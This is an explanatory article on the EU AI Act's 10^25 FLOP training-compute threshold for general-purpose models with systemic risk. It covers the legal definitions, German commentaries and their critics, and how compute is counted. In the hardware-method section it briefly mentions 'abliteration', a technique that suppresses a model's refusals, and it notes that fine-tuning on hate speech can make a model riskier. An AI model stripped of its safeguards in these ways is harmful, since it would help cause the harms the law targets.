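# Why the scale of training compute is used as a proxy for the danger of general-purpose AI models

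## General-purpose AI models, training compute and the European threshold

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies that make the most capable AI models. The main test for whether a model belongs to this class is its training compute, the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations used to train it. If the total exceeds 10^25, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as one that poses systemic risk. Training compute serves as a proxy for the model's danger, which is much harder to measure.

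How well training compute indicates a model's danger is disputed. German-language legal commentaries explain the rule by arguing that more compute makes a model's outputs less predictable and the model more dangerous to its users. Critics respond that compute is a crude measure of risk.

### What a model is and how training makes one

A general-purpose AI model is a very large formula. A computer turns the input, often text, into numbers and runs them through a long sequence of multiplications and additions to get an output. The formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what the model does. Training sets them by repeatedly adjusting them to correct the model's errors on data.

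A model with a single parameter, w, might predict a number y by multiplying an input x by w. If w starts at 2 and the data contain the pair x = 3, y = 9, the model outputs 6, which is 3 too low, so the squared error is 9. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. Because the slope is negative, a larger w would shrink the error, so the training program increases w by a small step, say 0.01 times 18, to 2.18. The same input now yields 6.54, and the squared error drops to about 6.05. This correction took half a dozen multiplications and subtractions.

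A language model is trained in the same way, but with billions of parameters. Software splits the training text into short pieces called tokens. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Because the text itself supplies the right answers, developers can train on trillions of tokens without labelling them by hand, which the Act calls self-supervision. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, selected sets of examples. The amount of arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of parameters in use, so a training run requires more computation when the model is larger or the dataset is longer.

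The same trained model can then translate a contract or find the error in a computer program, and the law uses that breadth to define general-purpose models. Point 63 on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products, however its maker brings it to market. Models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release fall outside the definition.

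Generality has no unit of measurement, so the AI Act also uses scale to identify general-purpose models, before it considers their risk. Recital 98, quoted in the European Commission's questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, proposes regarding a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale.

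A model is also distinct from the product built around it, and the compute threshold applies to the model. *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, a guide by RTR, Austria's regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, lists GPT-4 as a model and ChatGPT, which adds a user interface, as a system.

### One operation, and 10^25 of them

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in a form close to scientific notation, with a whole number of limited length scaled by an exponent. In base ten, 17.32 would be 1732 × 10^−2. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers in this form. RTR gives the example of 42 × 42 + 17.32, which takes two FLOP, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. The legal definition in Article 3(67) is slightly wider. It covers any "mathematical operation or assignment", so it includes steps that only store a value, which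 RTR's count leaves out.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, as kilometres measure distance. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed, and the two are often confused because their abbreviations are nearly identical.

The threshold is 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. By RTR's figures, a current smartphone chip manages a few trillion operations per second and would have to run nonstop for 100,000 years to reach it. A home graphics card is more than forty times as fast but would still need about 2,500 years. Data-centre chips reach almost 2,000 trillion operations per second on simple calculations. One of them would need roughly 160 years, and ten thousand would need about six days, if they ran at full speed throughout, which they don't in real training.

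No private person trains a model on this scale, but a well-funded company can. The Commission, relying on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, says a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which the company released for anyone to download in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train according to RTR, nearly four times the threshold.

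### From the number to the legal duties

Under Article 51(1)(a), in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. These are to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can also classify a model this way by its own decision if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

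Under Article 51(2), a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold, but until either happens, training compute is used in place of an evaluation of the model's capabilities.

The threshold of 10^25 operations is used in place of a comparison between models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. This standard is relative, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may be ordinary in 2026, but the threshold stays the same until someone amends it.

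The class takes its name from the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it. Article 51 applies the systemic-risk label on the basis of capability, with compute as the presumed sign of capability, and does not require anyone to show that a particular model poses such a risk.

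The label has consequences. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use, as the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* has it;
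- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Developers who publish their models under a free licence also lose an exemption from part of the documentation duties. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute well in advance, as the Commission points out, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. A regulator that relied on test results would have to wait until the model was finished.

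Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers in the systemic-risk class, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

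The 2026 reform of the Act did not change the threshold. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the law. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains no amendments to Articles 51 to 55 and does not alter the definitions of a general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities or systemic risk.

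### From capability to danger

The legislators gave their reasons for the threshold in recital 111, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of the Act and guide how courts read them. The recital, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. This claim is limited to what models can do, applies to the state of the art at that date, and leaves room for other approximations. RTR likewise describes the number of operations as a substitute for the power of a model. Tristan Marcelin writes in *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

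Recital 111 links compute to danger indirectly, through capability. The legislators start from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but the recital contains no argument for it. They also ask that thresholds and benchmarks be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

According to Recital 110, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a law firm's copy of the article with its recitals, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". The harms it covers include easier access to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, discrimination and disinformation. The recital also lists factors besides capability that influence these risks: misuse, reliability, security, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, how its maker releases it, and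 whether someone can remove its safeguards. Two models with the same training compute could differ on every one of these factors, because a count of training operations does not measure any of them.

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so the connection between capability and systemic risk holds partly by definition. Establishing whether highly capable models in fact cause more harm than less capable ones requires evidence from outside the statute.

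These texts give much less support to the idea that models become less predictable as training runs grow. Recital 110 lists reliability without mentioning compute. Recital 111 states that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market", but this concerns how much is known at release, not whether larger training runs make outputs harder to predict. Commentators make that claim and use it to link the size of a training run to the danger.

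With their addition, the inference from compute to danger has four links:

1. Operations counted: it is possible to establish, reliably enough for a legal rule, how many FLOP went into a model.
2. Capability: models with more training compute are more capable, and the relation is close enough for 10^25 FLOP to pick out the most advanced ones.
3. Unpredictability: as compute and capability grow, it becomes harder to foresee what a model will output.
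4. Harm: models of this kind do more damage, or make serious damage more likely.

The commentators' argument requires all four links, but the statute does not require the one about unpredictability. A model that gave every customer who asked correct help with designing a pathogen would be entirely predictable and very dangerous, and recital 110 plainly covers it. The commentators also write about danger to the model's users, while Article 3(65) is mostly about the market, the public and society as a whole.

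## The rationale in German legal commentaries

A German legal commentary (*Kommentar*) explains a statute article by article, in numbered paragraphs called marginal notes. The editors assign the articles to professors, judges and practising lawyers, who sign their own parts. The citation "Wendehorst, in: Martini/Wendehorst, Art. 3 Rn. 417" means that Christiane Wendehorst wrote marginal note 417 on Article 3 in the commentary she edits with Mario Martini.

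Commentaries have no legal force, but German judges routinely cite them, and a lawyer who is unsure what a provision means will usually look there first. Once most commentators agree on a point, lawyers call their view the prevailing opinion (*herrschende Meinung*), and a court that departs from it normally explains why. Commentators have more room to interpret a new statute, because courts have issued few judgments on it. Their influence on how the AI Act is read has a limit, because the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the final interpretation of European law. That court compares the official language versions and is not bound by the prevailing opinion in Germany.

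Several works cover the rules on general-purpose models. C.H. Beck published Martini and Wendehorst's commentary in 2024, with a part on Article 51 by Bernsteiner and Schmitt. The publisher also runs BeckOK KI-Recht, an online commentary. Bomhard, Pieper and Wende edit another commentary, and Schwartmann, Keber and Zenner's book is a guide for practitioners. Zankl's *KI-VO*, from Austria, discusses Article 51 from page 748. Most of this literature costs money, but the commentary that the media lawyer Jörg Ukrow wrote for the Medienanstalt RLP, the media authority of Rhineland-Palatinate, is free to download. It covers the opening articles of the Act, down to the definition of a floating-point operation in Article 3(67).

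### The argument and its unconfirmed author

The German commentaries are credited with the rationale that more training compute makes a model less predictable and more dangerous to its users, but it has no confirmed author. Ukrow's notes on Article 3 do not contain this rationale.

The closest evidence of the commentaries' view goes against the rationale. *Der EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Müller and Kuqi, 2025), a computer science seminar paper at the University of Halle, cites marginal note 38 by Bernsteiner and Schmitt in the Martini/Wendehorst commentary for the argument that a more mature model may produce *less* risky outputs. This is a second-hand report of half a sentence, and "more mature" (*ausgereifter*) could just as easily mean carefully finished as large. Still, it is a reason against treating the rationale as the prevailing opinion.

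Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The more computation goes into training, the more a model can do.
2. The more a model can do, the harder it is to foresee what it will put out in a given case.
3. People cannot protect themselves well against outputs that they do not foresee.
4. The law should impose duties in advance where the danger to people is greater.
5. A regulator can check a compute total more easily than it can check the danger itself.

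The first three claims imply that a model trained with more compute exposes its users to more danger, and the last two turn this into an argument for a compute threshold.

The claim about foreseeability is in tension with the claim about capability, and recital 111 supports only the latter. Müller and Kuqi use unpredictability as an argument against the threshold. They argue that modern models can develop unforeseeable capabilities that are not directly proportional to the training effort, so the effort is a poor guide to what a model can do. If they are right, a commentator who stresses how unpredictable large models are weakens the legislators' stated reason for counting operations.

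A defender of the proxy can answer that the two claims concern different things. Compute could indicate a model's general level of capability without showing which particular skills it has or how it will answer a particular question, just as an insurer can forecast the number of road accidents in a city without knowing who will have one. Whether models behave this way has to be measured.

The inference from unforeseen outputs to danger also needs further support. A small, badly trained model often produces nonsense that nobody could have foreseen, but the nonsense rarely hurts anyone. Unforeseen outputs become dangerous when a model is good enough for people to trust it with something important, or capable enough to do serious damage when it goes wrong. The argument therefore relies on capability both to explain why outputs are unpredictable and to explain why that unpredictability is dangerous.

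Read this way, the rationale is compatible with the point that Müller and Kuqi take from Bernsteiner and Schmitt, that stronger models may produce less risky outputs. Suppose a weak model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred uses, at an average cost of one euro, and a strong model does so once in a thousand uses, at an average cost of fifty euros because people rely on it for more serious work. The expected harm per use is one cent for the weak model and five cents for the strong one. These invented numbers show only that a model with less risky outputs can still be more dangerous, and that whether it is depends on how often each model errs and how much harm each error causes, which a compute total does not measure.

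### Danger, risk and regulation by type

German administrative law distinguishes danger from risk, which affects how a German lawyer understands this argument. A danger (*Gefahr*) exists when a situation is sufficiently likely, if nobody intervenes, to soon damage something the law protects, such as life, health or property. The authority must base its forecast on facts, and the more serious the possible damage, the lower the probability it has to show. A risk (*Risiko*) exists when harm is possible but too unlikely or too poorly understood to support such a forecast.

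The police may act against a danger under their general powers, but the state generally needs a statute that provides for precautions (*Vorsorge*) before it can take them against a mere risk. The Federal Immission Control Act, the main German law on industrial emissions, covers both dangers and risks. Its Section 5 obliges plant operators to prevent harmful effects on their surroundings and, as a separate duty, to take precautions against them.

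In the AI Act, "risk" covers both what German lawyers call danger and what they call risk. Article 3(2) defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and sets no minimum probability.

In German legal terms, the compute threshold is plainly a precaution, because nobody can forecast from a total of 2 × 10^25 operations that a particular model will soon injure someone. The rationale is worded in terms of danger, but it justifies action against a risk. This may be why unpredictability appeals to German lawyers as a reason for the threshold. If an authority cannot foresee what a model will do, it cannot make the forecast that a finding of danger requires, so it can act early only as a precaution.

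Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, takes a related view of the Act in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), though he doesn't use the German terms. He argues that systemic risk works less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about these models, and that the Act makes this uncertainty permanent when it should have resolved it. His criticism also bears on the German rationale. If ignorance is the reason for a duty, the duty should shrink as knowledge grows, but a duty tied to a fixed number of operations does not shrink automatically. Precaution also needs some limit, since something unforeseen is always possible. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, names precaution and proportionality as the two principles behind the controls that the Act imposes in advance.

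Legislatures often write precautionary rules that attach duties to everything with a certain easily checked feature, without asking whether the individual item is dangerous. German courts considered the limits of this method in cases about dog breeds. In 2002 the Federal Administrative Court objected to a Lower Saxony ordinance that restricted the keeping of certain breeds. It reasoned that science had not shown that breed alone makes a dog dangerous, that a suspicion of danger was not enough for a police ordinance, and that the legislature had to decide on precautions of this kind. Two years later the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a federal statute that banned the import of four breeds. It held that parliament could act on indications that these dogs become dangerous at least in combination with other factors, such as how their owners train them. Parliament also had to keep checking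 whether that assumption was correct and change the law if it was not.

European courts would judge the AI Act by European standards, so the dog cases are only an analogy. They do show what a German lawyer will ask about a rule that regulates by type. The lawyer will ask whether there is some factual basis for linking the feature to the harm, whether the legislature itself made the choice, and whether the rule can change as evidence comes in. The compute threshold does fairly well on all three questions, and unlike the import ban, it lets a provider try to show that its model is an exception. A plausible link between compute and serious harm would be enough to justify the threshold, even if the link didn't depend on large models being unpredictable.

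The rest of the Act helps explain why the type had to be defined by computation. Rohrßen (2024), in *KI & CE*, calls the Act the product safety law for artificial intelligence. It grades the duties for AI systems mainly by intended use, so software that sorts job applications carries more duties than a spam filter. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and Martini and Wiesehöfer observe that models with universal uses are hard to fit into a law that sorts by risk (*Neue Zeitschrift für Verwaltungsrecht*, 2024, cited by Ukrow in marginal note 623). The legislature therefore needed a feature of the model itself, such as the amount of computation used to train it.

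Regulation by type is also relevant to a dispute over the phrase "most advanced" in the definition of high-impact capabilities. In December 2025, Philipp Hacker, a professor of law and digital ethics at the European University Viadrina, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, described two readings. Under the dynamic reading, only the current leaders count, perhaps the top five chatbot models, and an older model leaves the class when a newer one overtakes it. Under the static reading, the standard stays near the level of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and rises slowly if at all.

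Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, prefer the static reading. They point out that GPT-4 did not become safer when OpenAI released GPT-4o, and that companies tend to look after their older models less. They also consider it almost impossible to reconcile a fixed number of operations with a standard that moves with every release. The number is less fixed than this suggests, since the Commission can amend it. But their point about risk is sound, because a model's place in a ranking is a poor guide to the damage it can do.

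### Ukrow on the origin and wording of the threshold

Ukrow's marginal notes 623 to 662 trace how the threshold entered the Act. The Commission's original proposal did not define general-purpose AI. The Council wanted to extend the rules for high-risk systems to it. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models". It also wanted to define "large training runs" as the production process of a powerful AI model that needs computing resources above "a very high threshold", but it gave no number for that threshold.

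Late in the negotiations, Germany, France and Italy argued for self-regulation of these models without sanctions. Ukrow describes a conflict between supporting the Union's own start-ups, Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI, and living up to its professed values. In the trilogue, the closing negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, the negotiators instead dropped the phrase "large training runs" (note 626) and put the figure of 10^25 operations into the operative text.

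The trilogue also added the terms now used with the figure. According to Ukrow, none of the three institutions' lists of definitions had previously included "high-impact capabilities" (638), "systemic risk" (642) or "floating-point operation" (655). Commentators therefore have little drafting history beyond the recitals to explain why the legislators chose computation, which may be one reason why a rationale of their own could become established.

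Haste could also explain a slip in the German version. Article 3(64) calls high-impact capabilities *Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft*, roughly "capabilities of great effect", but Article 51 calls them *Fähigkeiten mit hohem Wirkungsgrad*. Ukrow treats the difference as an editorial error (639) because the English and French versions use one term in both places, and he is surely right. The slip could mislead readers, because in German engineering *Wirkungsgrad* means efficiency, the ratio of useful output to input. A literal reader might think Article 51 is about models that achieve a lot with few resources, which a compute threshold tends to miss.

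Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if its effects can spread at scale across the whole value chain. Ukrow and Wendehorst both want to keep this condition from becoming so strict that few models meet it, but they disagree on how. Wendehorst, as Ukrow reports her position (648), would accept effects on single levels of the chain, or look for harm to several of the interests that the definition protects. Ukrow replies that the wording does not allow this, since it refers to the entire chain. He would instead set a very low bar for the *potential* to spread, and presume this potential once the other parts of the definition are met. He adds that this gives the Commission considerable latitude when it designates a model on its own initiative.

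Ukrow's solution fits the wording better, but it leaves less of the definition to be proven. Article 51(2) already presumes high-impact capabilities from compute. If lawyers also presume the potential to spread, only a significant impact on the Union market still needs separate evidence. Wendehorst's approach at least requires someone to examine where the effects occur.

Ukrow's notes contain an important mistake in treating the threshold as a measure of computing speed, when the Act counts total operations. In note 628 he gives the threshold as 10^25 "Floating Point Operations Per Second (FLOPS)", again with a reference to Martini and Wiesehöfer, and in note 659 he explains FLOPS as a unit for the speed of computers. He also expects quantum computing to increase the potential of such operations. In notes 641 and 662, however, he correctly describes the quantity as the cumulative amount of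 computation, including the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning.

German lawyers commonly mistake the threshold of 10^25 operations for a speed, measured in operations per second. Tim Schmetzer of the law firm Osborne Clarke gives the unit as "per second" in his 2025 conference slides. Beurskens (2025), of the Passau law faculty, writes "FLOPS" on a lecture slide, though the S may only mark a plural. A threshold of 10^25 operations per second would catch nothing, because a developer would need more than five billion current data-centre chips running at full speed to reach it. The mistake has not exempted any model from its obligations. But the rationale concerns the total computation used to train a model, so a reader who takes the threshold for a speed cannot make sense of it.

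### German objections and the replies to them

*Modifikation von GPAI-Modellen und ihre Rechtsfolgen* (Schmetzer, 2025), a set of slides about companies that modify someone else's model, ends with three objections to training compute as a legal criterion. Schmetzer doubts that the criterion will last and that training compute is connected to what a model can do. He also considers the criterion suitable only for assessing fine-tuning, specifically unsupervised fine-tuning, which uses unlabelled data.

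Defenders of the compute threshold largely concede that it may not last. Hacker and Holweg expect that progress in reinforcement learning and in distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one, may soon make high compute thresholds obsolete, and they cite the Chinese DeepSeek models as evidence. They answer that lawmakers can and must adapt a proxy over time. Article 51(3) of the statute requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make this necessary, though the Commission decides when that is. Schmetzer, however, doubts compute as a criterion, and a new number would not remove that doubt if compute stopped tracking capability.

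Hacker and Holweg defend compute as a proxy for capability by comparing it with the alternatives. They call a compute threshold "necessarily a crude instrument", but argue that every other proxy is crude too, including benchmark scores and the number of parameters, and that a compute threshold at least gives companies a bright line. Where the threshold misclassifies a model, they would decide the case outside the presumption. For example, a model distilled from one above the threshold has in essence inherited its capabilities, so they think the law should treat it accordingly unless someone shows otherwise. This approach works as long as such cases are rare. If many capable models reach the market with little training compute of their own, the Commission will have to examine them one at a time, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

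Schmetzer's point about fine-tuning also applies to the other cases in his slides, in which companies change a model's data sources or merge several models into one. Such changes can alter what a model does while adding hardly any training operations, so a test based on compute will not detect them. An example from Hacker and Holweg supports his point. Someone could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech from an internet forum and obtain a much riskier one. They propose a hybrid test, which combines a compute threshold with a structured search for risks that the modification creates or worsens. The objection arguably applies more strongly to the rules on who becomes the provider of a modified model than to Article 51(2), which concerns whether a model belongs among the most capable at all.

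Researchers outside the law firms have also objected. In spring 2025 the Commission asked in a public consultation whether training compute was, despite its shortcomings, currently the best metric for a model's generality and capabilities. FIZ Karlsruhe, a non-profit research institution, answered "No". According to the press release *Regulierung von universellen KI-Modellen* (2025), an interdisciplinary team prepared the submission. The team worried most that compute might become the sole criterion, and it pointed to Annex XIII, which lists the Act's further criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Defenders of the compute threshold rely on the same annex, so on systemic risk the two sides differ in emphasis.

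Müller and Kuqi focus on models below the threshold of 10^25 operations, which by their count only 22 known models had exceeded in August 2025. A model trained with 10^23 operations could, thanks to an efficient architecture or economical training, have capabilities that the rules wrongly treat as harmless, and the duties of Article 55 would then not apply to it. The operation count also doesn't show whether a developer spent part of its compute on making the model stable, safe or fair. They conclude that the threshold is a useful but incomplete first indicator, which qualitative analysis and safety assessments should follow.

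Many defenders of compute thresholds would agree that compute measures risk only roughly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, since capability is already an imperfect proxy and compute is one step further away. The paper therefore argues that compute should not be used directly in high-stakes decisions, such as whether a model's risk is acceptable. It nevertheless praises the AI Act, because crossing the threshold mainly leads to closer scrutiny of the model. If a harmless model is wrongly classified, its provider has to run some unnecessary tests but can still put it on the market. The error is more serious for a dangerous model below the threshold, because the Act requires no such tests until the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk.

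Hacker had made this complaint two years before his article with Holweg. Commenting on the political agreement of December 2023, Hacker (2023) called the minimum standards for all foundation models "extremely toothless". He wrote that even models trained with 10^24 operations posed safety and cybersecurity risks that the law could not leave to self-regulation. He objected to how high the legislators had set the threshold, not to measuring models by compute.

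## How training compute is counted and where the line was drawn

A provider that wants to know whether its model's training exceeded 10^25 operations estimates the total, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips it used and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow both methods, and any other that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

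### Six operations per parameter and token

When a language model processes a token, almost all the arithmetic consists of multiplying each parameter by one incoming number and adding the product to a running total. This forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes two operations per parameter.

Training adds a backward pass, which works through the model in reverse to find how each parameter contributed to the error. For every parameter, the computer calculates two slopes. The first shows how the error would change if the parameter changed, like the slope of −18 in the example with the single parameter w. The second shows how the error would change if the incoming number changed, and the computer uses it to calculate the slopes in the preceding layer. Each slope takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. Adjusting the parameters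 afterwards adds almost no computation, because the training program does it only once per batch, and a batch in a large run contains millions of tokens.

Two operations forward and four backward give the usual rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

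6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches the figure that RTR gives.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the passage, which takes more compute as passages get longer. The Commission cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula. They ignored attention for models whose width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) is much larger than a twelfth of the passage length. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384 and did most of its training on passages of 8,192 tokens, so attention added roughly 4 percent to the compute the formula counts. For passages of a million tokens, attention would take more compute than everything the formula counts.

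In a footnote, the European Commission compares the passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width. This is surely a mistake, because any model with a billion parameters would then pass the test even with passages of a billion tokens.

### Chips, time, speed and utilisation

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second and U the share of that speed they achieved on average. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies this formula to one short stage in the training of a small model. Eight chips with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 ran for 900 seconds at 30 percent utilisation:

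8 × 900 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.30 ≈ 4.9 × 10^18

Utilisation (U) is the hardest of the four numbers to determine, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A provider far below the threshold can avoid the problem by assuming full utilisation, or U = 1. For its largest model, *Thomson* gives a total of 4.6 × 10^23 operations, which would have been 7.1 × 10^23 at full utilisation, and both figures are far below 10^25.

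The same formula can be used to estimate the cost of reaching the threshold. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed Nvidia H100 chips capable of 2,000 trillion operations per second, running at 40 percent utilisation. Reaching 10^25 operations then takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 6.9 million dollars at two dollars an hour. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and failed attempts, which gave about 10 million dollars for 10^25 and 104 million for 10^26. These figures are lower than the tens of millions of euros that the Commission quotes for 10^25, partly because Clark assumed a fast, low-precision number format and cheap bulk rental.

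### What the cumulative total includes

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Under Recital 111, this includes the computation used in every activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining (the long first stage on a broad mass of data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by a model).

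The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. Writing text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes comparatively little compute. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, or 8 percent of the threshold. A developer that merges several models has to add up their training compute.

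Providers may leave out:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody can reliably tell it from other public data;
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them;
- the training of the large parent model in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning;
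- the recomputation of intermediate results that chips discarded to save memory.

The exemption for parent models matters most. A developer who privately distilled a small model from a trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B would have to count the 8 × 10^23 operations used to generate those tokens, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 used to train Llama 3.1 405B itself.

The exemption for recomputation mainly affects the hardware method. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a provider who reports the chips' total will overstate the legal figure by a third.

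It is also unclear when the count ends. Under Recital 111, it stops at deployment, but the European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the large pretraining run, even after release, as development of the same model. It expects providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. A model could therefore enter the systemic-risk class through later updates. This reading goes further than the recital's wording, but it makes it harder for providers to stay below the threshold by releasing a model early and finishing its training afterwards.

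### The marker at 10^23 and the one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines also use training compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

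The Commission derived the marker from the billion parameters in recital 98. By the 6PD rule, a model of that size reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and found that their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. Its draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its earlier example models, which universities and research non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

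The marker of 10^23 operations is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while a model trained with fewer than 10^23 is still general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Under the 6PD rule, further training of a whole model takes six operations per parameter per token, just as the original training did. The number of parameters therefore cancels out, and the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would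 be 5.2 trillion tokens.

Hardly anyone fine-tunes on that scale, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. The 15-minute stage in the hardware example was a trial of abliteration, a technique that suppresses a model's tendency to refuse requests. It used 4.9 × 10^18 operations. The guidelines' lowest threshold for models of unknown compute is a third of 10^23 operations, almost 7,000 times as much.

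Schmetzer works through an example in which a model is modified several times in succession. The original model took 10^24 operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 3.33 × 10^23.

| Fine-tuning | Compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.26 × 10^23 | 1.26 × 10^23 |
| Second | 1.1025 × 10^23 | 2.3625 × 10^23 |
| Third | 1.155 × 10^23 | 3.5175 × 10^23 |

No single fine-tuning comes close to the threshold, but the third takes the total over it. The guidelines do not address successive modifications, so adding them up is Schmetzer's interpretation. It is sensible, because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting a large modification into smaller ones. It would be harder to defend if three unrelated companies had each done one of the fine-tunings, since the last company would then become a provider largely because of what the others did.

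If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10^25 operations when the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. (Schmetzer's slides mistakenly give the full 10^25 and 10^23.) This fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If a model without systemic risk took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^24 without becoming a provider. If the original developer keeps the figure secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the limit is 3.3 × 10^22, a fiftieth as much.

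### Where 10^25 came from

The threshold entered the Act only in the trilogue. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes the agreement of 8 December 2023 from a leaked compromise text that the Spanish Council presidency had distributed the day before. By this account, the threshold was already 10^25. Kutterer traces the two-tier structure partly to the Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, which also place extra duties on the largest companies. A footnote in the paper contains the common error of describing the unit of compute as a speed.

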